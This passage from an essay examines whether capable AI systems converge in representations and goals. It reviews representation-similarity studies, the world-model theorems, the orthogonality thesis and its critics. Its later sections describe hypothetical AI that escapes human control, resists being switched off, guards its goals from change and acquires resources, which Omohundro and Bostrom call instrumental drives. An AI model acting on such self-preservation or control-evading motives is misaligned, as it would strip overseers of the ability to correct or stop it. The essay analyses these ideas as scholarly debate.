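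Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and several other measures of the overall arrangement also lost most of their upward trend. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more able, the pairs agreed more on which items were close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and see it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

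CKA differs from the neighbour score in two ways, however. It covers the whole set instead of small neighbourhoods, and it depends on how similar two items are, not just on which items go together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these differences by counting the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items. The count therefore covers the whole set but ignores the lengths of the links. Agreement on links generally rose with model size, as agreement on neighbours did, and exceeded chance in all 204 pairs of models.

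You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if the models disagreed about its length. Under the mildest rule, a 10 per cent disagreement reduced the weight to about 0.91, and the average scores kept 83 to 86 per cent of their value. Under a rule a hundred times as strict, they kept less than 6 per cent. Some drop was inevitable, because a stricter rule penalises every mismatch more heavily. But the advantage of larger models also faded as the rule became stricter, which is better evidence against convergence in distances.

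In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both studies in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They pointed out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one.

They also argue that calibration can subtract too much from CKA scores. The chance score for shared neighbours is the same in every pair of layers, but the chance score for CKA varies, and the threshold is set by the layers where it is highest. Suppose the best real match scores 0.6 in layers where chance would give 0.1, while chance would give 0.5 in some other layers. Calibration then subtracts about 0.5 from the best match, rather than 0.1.

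Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model. A correlation of 1 means the score always rose with size, and −1 means it always fell.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
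| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families, so convergence in the overall arrangement remains possible. But their explanation is incomplete, because they had not predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best match would also reverse the LLaMA-1 trend. Scaling the networks' numbers differently reversed the BLOOMZ trends for both shared neighbours and CKA. Two of the families also included only three model sizes, too few to establish any trend.

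### Broad categories and fine distinctions

The size of the test set matters as much as the choice of measure. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision model with a language model on sets of up to 15 million items. With ten neighbours per item, the similarity score fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 items to 0.008 on the largest set.

In a small set, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be just another vehicle. In a set of millions, where better matches are available, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so a large set doesn't by itself eliminate agreement. Vision and language models also continued to agree when each neighbourhood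 grew with the set, to 1 per cent of all items.

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it as the set grows. Koepke and colleagues themselves conclude something similar, that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but differ within them. As with the eye, the degree of convergence depends on how detailed the description is.

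Koepke and colleagues tested whether more detailed captions would close the gap between vision and language models. They tried captions of up to 500 words, and agreement rose at first but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. Different language models agreed closely about fine distinctions within a category. This detail therefore isn't just noise, and vision and language models each represent it consistently but in different ways.

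Koepke and colleagues also tested the prediction that language models would keep becoming more like vision models as they improved. They repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. The recent models scored higher on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but their agreement with vision models had levelled off. However, the trend toward greater agreement partly continued on two of the measures Huh and colleagues used, and all the vision models came from one family, so the result weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it.

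Even unlimited data about the same world may not determine the distances between representations in a network. Many networks end in a layer that takes weighted sums of the numbers before it. Doubling those numbers and halving the weights would leave the output unchanged, and more complicated stretching can cancel out too. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to reproduce their inputs, starting from different random settings. Without further constraints, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size matched in neighbours or distances within the tolerance set in advance. With weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, they matched reliably given about 4,000 examples or more.

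In these networks, whether two representations match depends on weight decay, a technical choice that has nothing to do with the world they represent. More realistic image networks were less sensitive to this choice. Given enough images, they represented the same images as neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted.

### Does a similar arrangement have the same meaning?

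Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that no similarity score can establish what a state represents. Suppose a state occurs when a network sees a dog and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the network is wrong about the horse. Or it might represent dogs or badly lit horses, in which case the network is right both times. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlations can't solve it because they are the same on either reading, so even a perfect similarity score between two networks with this state wouldn't show which reading is correct.

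One common answer is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that this function depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. Some versions derive functions from biological evolution, which would exclude AI systems. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning, so a trained network could have them. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to trace how later parts of a network use a state. They accept that networks may organise information in similar ways, but deny that this shows the networks are recovering the structure of reality.

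This objection works against the most ambitious reading of the hypothesis. A representation has to stand for something and the algorithm has to use it, and a similarity score tests neither. An older technique called model stitching comes closer to testing use. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image-recognition network to the later layers of another, with a simple learned conversion between them. The combined network still performed well, although the two original networks had learned from different sets of photographs. The later layers could evidently use the output of the other network's early layers, at least after conversion.

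### Two procedures for adding on a clock

Networks with similar representations may still use them in different procedures. The standard example is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained on such sums place the numbers around circles and add the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2.

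*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and reports that very similar networks often learn a different one, called Pizza. Networks that learn Pizza take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding the angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 1 and 1 is at 1, on the opposite side of the clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every pair that does so has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the answer.

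This method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. Networks compensate by running several imperfect copies of the method at once, each with the numbers in a different order around the circle. As the researchers varied a network's width and the strength of its attention (the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input), the network switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other.

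Both kinds of network can do the sums, so they have the same capability. Both also represent numbers as positions on circles, so at this level of detail they have the same representation, but they use different algorithms.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the Clock and Pizza procedures share an algorithm when described more abstractly. It relates both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Clock and Pizza networks both do something roughly similar. Each group of artificial neurons narrows the answer to a set of more or less evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one. In one Pizza network, a neuron that responded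 strongly to a number also responded to the numbers four above and four below it.

The two findings are compatible because the networks follow the same outline but carry it out differently, as McClamrock warned two programs could.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

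The theorem assumes that the environment is always in one of a number of states, that the agent can see which, and that each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and must always make the same choice in the same circumstances. It is given goals, which can include sequences of steps, and its chance of success must be close to the best possible for every goal up to a certain length.

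Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot succeeds in opening a sticky door. She gives it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a blue button and then open the door more than *k* times in ten attempts, or press a red button and then open it *k* times or fewer. A competent robot will press the button that gives it the better chance.

If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the probability of seven or more successes is 0.65, so the robot presses blue when *k* is 6. The probability of eight or more is 0.38, so it presses red when *k* is 7. The observer can infer from this switch that the rate is about 70 per cent, even if she never sees the robot try the door. She could estimate it more precisely with a hundred attempts instead of ten, and she could recover all the probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state and action.

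*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. The result still holds if the agent chooses partly at random or sees only part of the state, and the agent only needs to be competent at goals with two subgoals. But the result fails in some partly hidden worlds. If every state looks the same to the agent, its best choices may not depend on the probabilities, and then nobody can recover them from its behaviour. The paper also notes that the goals used in the original proof require the agent to judge which of two events is more likely, as the robot does when it chooses a button, and not to move intelligently around the world. This makes it less surprising that an agent good at these goals must have information about probabilities.

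If two agents meet the theorem's original conditions in the same environment, their models must agree to within a certain error, even if their designs differ greatly. This is a better reason to expect convergence than a trend in similarity scores, but it applies only to what information the agents have, not how they store it. One agent might store the probabilities in an explicit table, while another spreads them across thousands of connections. The theorem also assumes a given division of the world into states, so it can't show that two agents would draw the same distinctions on their own. And it requires competence at a broad range of goals, so it guarantees nothing about an agent that is very good at some goals and very bad at others.

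The theorem constrains what a capable agent in effect believes about the world, but not what it ultimately wants. The observer supplies all the goals in the proof, which assumes that the agent is willing to pursue any of them. Two robots could both know that the door opens seven times in ten, even if only one of them wants it open.

### How independent are the networks?

Agreement between networks is evidence of convergence only if no common source explains it, which is hard to establish for large AI systems. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books. Koepke and colleagues found broad agreement between vision and language models, but remark that this is to be expected given overlapping internet data. Even collections that share no items may reflect the same human interests, because people decide what to photograph and write about.

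Huh and colleagues mention several other sources of similarity. AI systems are becoming more similar in design. Many researchers aim for human-like reasoning, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs that happen to suit the available chips also tend to succeed, an effect the computer scientist Sara Hooker named the hardware lottery.

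Developers sometimes copy more directly, by training one model on another's outputs. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training one of Meta's LLaMA models on about 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. If Alpaca and the OpenAI model answer a question the same way, the similarity may come from that training.

The choice of test items can also make networks look alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data it receives, and argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement between networks. If the test pictures fall into a few obvious groups, almost any competent networks will agree about them. The paper adds that researchers have no consensus on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

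One comparison suggests that networks agree less when they have less in common. Shi and colleagues increased a test set from 256 images to 16,384 while still comparing only the ten nearest neighbours of each item. Language models of the same design that differed only in the random choices made during training kept almost the same agreement score. Pairs of vision models typically lost more than half of theirs, and pairs of a vision model and a language model lost about 90 per cent. But the models in these mixed pairs also received different kinds of input, so the comparison can't separate the effect of shared origins from that of input.

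Brains didn't learn from the internet, so they seem more independent of AI systems than those systems are of each other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. Most used a model's internal numbers to predict the brain activity of people reading, hearing or watching the same material. Several found that larger models gave better predictions, and López-Cardona and colleagues think the evidence as a whole supports the Platonic hypothesis.

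One of the reviewed studies, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. When they allowed for the longer lists of numbers in larger models, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. This result resembles the bias that Gröger and colleagues found in CKA, and weakens the case that larger models are becoming more like brains. Language models also learned from text that people wrote, so they and brains have a common source.

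A stricter test would use networks of different designs, trained on data that people had little part in selecting. One network might learn from radar echoes and another from underwater microphones, and researchers could compare how the two represent the same passing ships, whales and storms. If the representations matched on fine distinctions as well as broad categories, shared human-selected data could not explain the match.

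## Why would equal ability not bring equal goals?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He wrote that it "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". This would explain why two agents, like the robots at the sticky door, can know the same facts and want different things. Two men can use reason to establish that a jug contains water, but only the one who is thirsty will drink from it. According to IAI's *How Would Hume Explain Our Political Divisions?*, Hume thought that passions, which we would now call emotions, feelings or desires, directly produce all our intentional actions.

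The biologist Daniel McShea applied this idea to evolution in *Logic, passion and the problem of convergence* (2017). He thinks the usual division of intelligence into reason and emotion is confused. On Hume's view, a dieter who refuses a cake does so because her wish to be healthy is stronger than her wish for cake, though we might say that her reason overcame her emotion. Calculation only shows her that the two wishes conflict, and could not make her refuse by itself.

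McShea separates logic, calculation and problem-solving from wants, preferences, cares and emotions, which splits the question of whether human-style intelligence would evolve again into two. He argues that logic and problem-solving are likely to recur in thinking species, but that our wants and emotions are much less likely to.

His forecast is conditional and seems to need at least three assumptions. First, the two groups of capacities must be distinct enough to evolve separately. Second, thinking species in different places must face problems with a similar structure, so that the same logic helps all of them. Third, a species' wants must depend more on the accidents of its ecology and history than its logic does. The electric fish and the crows lend some support to the second assumption. The third is less secure, because natural selection may favour some motives almost everywhere.

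When Hume called reason the slave of the passions, he may have been making a broader claim, that reason has no authority in either science or morality. *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity* adopts this reading from the economist Robert Sugden. If it is right, Hume was not describing people who use reason as a tool for satisfying their preferences. The modern argument about goals uses that description, so it needs a justification that doesn't depend on Hume.

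### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the separation to all possible minds. He proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals.

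Bostrom warns against judging other minds by the people we know. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains of nearly identical design, so although they seem very different to us, they were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind could differ from ours much more. It might want only to count the grains of sand on an island or to calculate more digits of pi.

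Bostrom adds that the thesis would gain support from Hume's theory but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can motivate people without a desire, a mind might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them. It might also be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or work so differently from us that it had nothing we could call a belief or a desire. Bostrom offers these as ways the thesis could be true, but he doesn't show that any of them is actual.

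Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defends a narrower version at greater length. He starts with scientists, nearly all of them very intelligent, whose politics and ethics have varied widely. J. Robert Oppenheimer, for example, was on the left and John von Neumann on the right. Armstrong recognises that this is only a hint. It is a weak one, since all his scientists were human and presumably shared most ordinary human wants.

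He argues mainly by showing how much a critic of the thesis has to accept. Suppose no highly able agent could have some goal *G*. Then a society that badly wanted to build an agent with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. No course of training or evolution could produce one either. The society could not even organise itself to achieve *G*, because it would then be an able agent with that goal.

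Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward its designer specifies. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines a being with similar powers designing a physically possible agent to pursue its goal. This step is weaker than it looks, because even the best agent the being could design might not be very good at pursuing that goal.

A better argument uses an oracle, a system that accurately predicts what would happen if someone took a given action. An agent of ordinary ability, with any goal, could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the best. Together they would form a highly able agent with the ordinary agent's goal. A critic would have to say that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would stop working for agents with the wrong goals. Either claim could be true, but both are odd things to believe about a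 general skill like prediction.

### Two agents with one model

The core of the case fits in one formula. Let *P*(*s*|*a*) be the probability, according to the agent's model of the world, that action *a* leads to outcome *s*. Let *U*(*s*) be how much the agent values that outcome. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ *P*(*s*|*a*) *U*(*s*)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The model appears only in *P* and the goal only in *U*.

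Suppose two agents are each deciding what to do with a piece of land. Action A yields a forest with probability 0.8 and a mine with probability 0.2, while action B yields a forest with probability 0.1 and a mine with probability 0.9. One agent assigns a value of 1 to a forest and 0 to a mine, and the other assigns 0 to a forest and 1 to a mine.

| Action | Chance of forest | Chance of mine | Score for the forest agent | Score for the mine agent |
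|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The forest agent chooses A and the mine agent chooses B. They agree about every probability and search the options in the same way, and an engineer could turn one into the other by swapping two numbers.

Now suppose that both agents become more able and discover two new actions. Action C yields a forest with probability 0.95 and otherwise a mine, while action D yields a mine with probability 0.98 and otherwise a forest. The forest agent switches to C and the mine agent to D. Each is now better at getting what it wants, but neither has moved towards the other's goal. Their effects on the land have moved further apart, as the gap between their chances of producing a forest has grown from 70 to 93 percentage points.

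The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that a very clever agent could still want mines, or something similarly narrow, for their own sake. If rich aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, because we would only need to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given plan would produce. Another mind could answer the same questions and act directly on the answers without being paid.

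*Orthogonality*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more everyday example. A parent who had to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family would keep making them even though cubes are boring. In a different mind, the calculations the parent uses to make cubes could drive action on their own, without the goal of feeding a family.

The paid worker also has other human motives, some of which might help with the work. A curious person may notice things about metal that a mind obsessed with paperclips would miss. Yudkowsky replies that an agent able to see that research would lead to more paperclips would do the research for that reason. This is convincing when the benefit is foreseeable, but less so for discoveries nobody could have expected to be useful. Even then, an agent might learn from experience that unplanned exploration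 tends to lead to useful discoveries.

### Four claims with one name

People use "orthogonality" for at least four different claims, and the forest and mine agents support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Meaning | Support from the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Equally able agents with very different final goals can exist | Strong |
| No convergence | Greater ability does not push goals together | Strong for agents of this design, weak for minds whose goals change as they learn |
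| No correlation | Among the minds that actually come into existence, ability is no guide to goals | None |
| No extra difficulty | An agent can pursue any tractable goal as well as the task itself allows | Partial |

Bostrom and Armstrong mainly defend the possibility that equally able minds could have different goals. One such pair is enough to refute the inference from equal ability to equal goals, because that inference would have to hold for every pair of minds. But it doesn't show that any other pair will differ. Two teams working separately might both build forest agents.

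Armstrong points out that most agents would have a reason to resist convergence of goals. An agent that wanted mines and was building a more able successor would try to make the successor want mines too. If goals always converged, this attempt would have to fail even when the agent saw the danger and took precautions. He finds it more plausible that able minds might be unable to have some kinds of goal, which would contradict the thesis without implying that they all want the same thing. He also asks why builders who failed to give a mind the goals they intended should all err in the same direction, when their mistakes might as easily make goals more varied.

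The claim about correlation needs different evidence. A car of any colour can have any engine, but if a carmaker sells its fastest model only in red, speed and colour will be correlated. Ability and goals could be correlated in the same way if the processes that produce able minds also tend to produce particular goals. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a highly intelligent agent any goal. He suggests that a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. If so, some goals would be more common than others among the minds that people build. If Anyone Builds It likewise accepts that every method of growing AI systems makes some preferences easier to instil.

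The last claim in the table is Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis. He holds that an agent that wants paperclips need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature, and that the only difficulty is that of making paperclips. The formula partly supports this, since it works the same way whatever *U* is. But an agent that can rewrite itself also has to work out how to keep pursuing its goal and how to build successors that will. Yudkowsky accepts that it would count against his claim if this were especially hard for some goals. The forest and mine agents never rewrite themselves, so they can't show whether it is.

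### Pairings that fail

Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals are beyond a weak mind. A bee can want nectar, but it presumably can't want to keep a promise or prove a theorem, because it has no concept of either. Bostrom similarly notes that a very simple system might not have enough memory to store a complicated set of wants, let alone use them in its decisions. Armstrong also imagines extreme goals that no agent could do much with, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or one that would take its owner twenty years to consult.

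Some goals undermine ability. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent. An agent that wants above all to impress people who admire stupidity can indirectly have the same problem. Armstrong therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals too complex to use.

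A particular design may also exclude goals that another design would allow. Yudkowsky mentions a computable relative of AIXI whose goals can concern only its own inputs, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to give it the goal of creating large diamonds in the outside world. He doesn't think this threatens the thesis, which requires only that some design can have each goal. But it matters when comparing real minds, because brains and trained networks come in a limited number of designs.

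The definition of intelligence causes a subtler problem. If intelligence just means skill at reaching one's goals, then an agent's goals have no bearing on how intelligent it is, and the definition already contains part of the conclusion. The thesis still isn't trivial, because the definition can determine how to score an agent with a strange goal, but not whether any such agent could score highly. A richer definition that also required reasonable goals would make little practical difference, since the mine agent would dig just as many mines even if it no longer counted as intelligent.

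The forest and mine agents also show that success at one's own goals is a poor measure of ability. With the original two actions, the forest agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the mine agent 90 per cent, although they reason identically. An agent that wanted only for the sun to rise would succeed more often than either, whatever its ability. A fair comparison must give both agents the same range of tasks, and it then measures what they can do when they have a reason to try.

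### Would a more rational mind find the right goals?

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. Some also think that a sufficiently rational mind would discover these truths and act on them. On this view, the mine agent's goal is like a false belief, which greater intelligence would tend to correct. Mathematicians can discover facts about prime numbers, which nobody can see or touch, so perhaps an able mind could also discover facts about value. Human history gives this some support, since many people have reasoned their way out of prejudices they grew up with.

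The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man with a preference that seems irrational in itself. The man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Bostrom replies that this may well be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. Similarly, even if moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still plan faultlessly.

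This reply protects the possibility claim, but a realist can still argue for convergence. If a mind surpasses us in every other kind of inquiry, its failure in this one would be surprising and need an explanation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows how much the realist needs. There has to be an objectively true morality. Any sufficiently intelligent agent has to be able to learn what it is. And any such agent that learns it has to be compelled to act on it. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. Someone who thought that the first was 70 per cent likely, and that each of the others was 70 per cent likely given those before it, should give the combination a probability of only

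0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

The last condition is the hardest to defend. An agent that wanted only to win at the board game Go might learn that its plan would break the Ten Commandments or cause great suffering, and carry on because it cared about neither. If Anyone Builds It suggests that a mind devoted to making titanium cubes could get top marks on a written ethics exam and still act only on its calculations about cubes.

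Some realists would answer that such a mind doesn't really understand goodness. Yudkowsky replies that it might still predict exactly what people would say and think about goodness, and have no other gap in its knowledge. If understanding goodness makes no difference to anything a mind can predict or bring about, a realist who insists on it has conceded that two minds could do equally well on every task while only one of them understands goodness and acts on it.

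Häggström admits a weakness in his defence of the thesis. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips, and this is part of what the realist denies. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

Even if the Tall Order were true, able minds might still differ in some of their goals. Häggström notes that the true morality might leave some choices open, and different agents could settle these differently. It might also require parents to put their own children first. Two parents who followed that principle would compete for the last place on a lifeboat, because each would want it for their own child.

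### Kant and the demands of agency

Followers of Immanuel Kant try to reach a similar conclusion without treating moral truths as facts that a mind discovers in the world. They hold that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to moral principles. Kant argued that a rational agent should act only on principles it could will everyone to follow. A person who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them.

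The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave one of the most explicit arguments of this type in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline, it asks an agent to reason as follows:

1. I act for purposes that I consider worth pursuing.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and some basic well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other agents should not take them from me.
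4. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant every other agent the same right.

Armstrong reports that the computer scientist András Kornai used Gewirth's argument as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. If the argument worked, the mine agent could not dig up someone's house without contradicting itself.

The third step is the most doubtful. The mine agent needs its freedom and will resist anyone who interferes, but it need not think that others should not interfere. It can treat them as it treats bad weather. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar objection in 1985. If the agent never claims a right for itself, the fourth step cannot extend that right to others.

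A Kantian may answer that a system like this isn't really an agent, because real agents hold themselves and others to standards. David Enoch replied to a related argument in 2006 by inventing the word "shmagent" for something that is just like an agent but lacks the commitments in question. Nobody has shown that a shmagent would be worse at predicting, planning or digging. So even if the Kantian is right about what full agency requires, we may not be able to infer from that what an able mind will do.

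Kant's test would in any case leave agents a good deal of freedom in what to want, because it mostly limits how people may pursue their purposes. Kant did name two ends that everyone should adopt, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. But a forest agent and a mine agent that both kept their promises and respected other people's property could still disagree about every vacant plot of land.

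### Are there two kinds of intelligence?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that the thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which only finds means to a given end. They object to its use in a well-known argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The argument first claims that AI may become more intelligent than humans and escape our control. It then adds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so the AI might want something fatal to us. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes meaning between these steps, because the first needs general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, while the second needs instrumental intelligence.

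Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. An AI that became dangerous while trying to win at Go would have to think like the general, looking beyond the board and noticing that it could bribe its opponent or that someone might switch it off. They ask why an agent capable of such thoughts would never conclude that some things matter more than winning. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent agent could not.

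Häggström answers that an agent can consider a thought without accepting it. An intelligent agent can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence leads it to reject the idea. It can also ask whether some other goal would be better than its own, but it needs a standard to judge by. If it wants only paperclips, it will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be the goal it already has.

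He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the agent adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The agent would then change its final goal for the sake of paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an agent with the goal of making paperclips could not look beyond that goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that an agent that did so would have had the goal of making paperclips only until something worthier came along. This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim hard to test, because anyone can redescribe a change of goal as the discovery of a more complicated goal that was there all along.

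His account of human beings raises a similar difficulty. He suggests that we revise our goals because we can't see clearly what we want, and he doubts whether we have final goals at all. This explains our flexibility without appealing to moral truth, but it also means that the most able minds we know don't fit the model his reply depends on. People usually have many conflicting wants and use some to criticise others, as when a man gives up gambling for his daughter's sake.

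Müller and Cannon's objection therefore weakens confident predictions about very able minds more than it weakens the inference at issue here. Even if every such mind reflected on its goals, two of them could start with different wants, judge by different standards and reach different conclusions. To show that the two minds would agree, Müller and Cannon would need something like the Tall Order, which they don't defend.

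### Do beliefs and wants come apart?

The formula for the forest and mine agents keeps *P* and *U* separate, but real minds may not. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor developed this objection in a 2024 essay, *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She rejects both the idea that all goals converge as intelligence increases and the strong idea that intelligence and goals vary independently. She describes the two as oblique, at an angle somewhere between parallel and perpendicular.

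One reason is that goals depend on concepts, and learning changes concepts. Suppose the forest agent began with only two categories, forests and mines, and then learned that some woods are ancient and others are plantations of a single kind of tree. Its *U* contains no number for a plantation. It has to extend its goal somehow, and the original goal may not determine how. Someone who has spent her life trying to please the spirits of a forest may even come to believe that there are none. She can't keep her old goal and just pursue it more efficiently.

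Limited memory and time are another reason. Many agents, including animals that act from habit, store a value for each action instead of working out its consequences every time. A forest agent of this kind would remember only that A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.1. These numbers combine what it believes with what it wants, so an engineer would have no separate *U* to swap. If the land could also have become a lake, the engineer could not tell from the numbers which action was likelier to produce a mine. The engineer would have to retrain the agent to make it want mines and be good at getting them.

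An outside observer may also be unable to tell from behaviour alone what an agent believes and what it wants. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and counts a soaking as a loss of 4. Ben thinks rain is only 10 per cent likely but hates getting wet, and counts a soaking as a loss of 20. Each expects to lose 2 by leaving the umbrella at home, so if each counts carrying it as a loss of 1, both will carry one. The observer could try to separate belief from desire by offering bets on the weather, but she would have to assume that money is worth as much to them in rain as in sunshine. The proof that general agents contain world models avoids this problem only because the observer supplies the goals.

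Barton and Barrett doubt that cognition should be treated as a separate stage, which also gives some reason to expect wants and problem-solving to mix. If they share so much machinery, McShea's two groups of capacities might not evolve as separately as his forecast requires. For example, it might be hard for a species to evolve our kind of social reasoning without caring about company.

A defender of orthogonality can accept nearly all of this. The possibility claim requires only one able agent for each goal, and that agent may be built as the formula describes even if no animal is. Bostrom explicitly allowed for minds without distinct beliefs and desires. Mixing beliefs and desires also doesn't make minds alike. If two people lost their faith in forest spirits, one might turn to conservation and the other to logging. But the objection weakens the claim that every tractable goal is equally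 easy to combine with ability, and it gives a reason to expect goals to change as a mind learns.

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes changes in a mind's goals as a path through the space of possible goals. A mind could settle at nearly any point in that space if the orthogonality thesis is right about convergence, but at only one if the Tall Order is right. He also considers an intermediate case with a limited number of resting points, each of which attracts the minds that start near it. Similarly, raindrops that fall close together on a mountain range usually end up in the same lake, but two that land on opposite sides of a ridge may reach different seas. In the intermediate case, two equally able minds would come to share a goal only if they had started in the region around the same resting point.

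## Which motives could recur all the same?

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. The minds that actually arise may still tend to want some of the same things, for at least three reasons. A motive may help with almost any other goal. Natural selection may tend to produce it in animals. Or agents without it, whatever their origin, may keep losing to agents that have it.

### Useful for almost anything

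Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the first reason in *The basic AI drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because he expected them to appear unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

In 2012 Bostrom extended the idea to intelligent agents in general and called it instrumental convergence. Agents with many different final goals would share some instrumental goals. For example, a robot needs to stay intact whether its goal is to fetch coffee or to count sand. Most agents would also try to keep their present goals, for the reason Häggström gave in the case of paperclips. This reasoning should apply to an intelligent species on another planet as much as to a machine.

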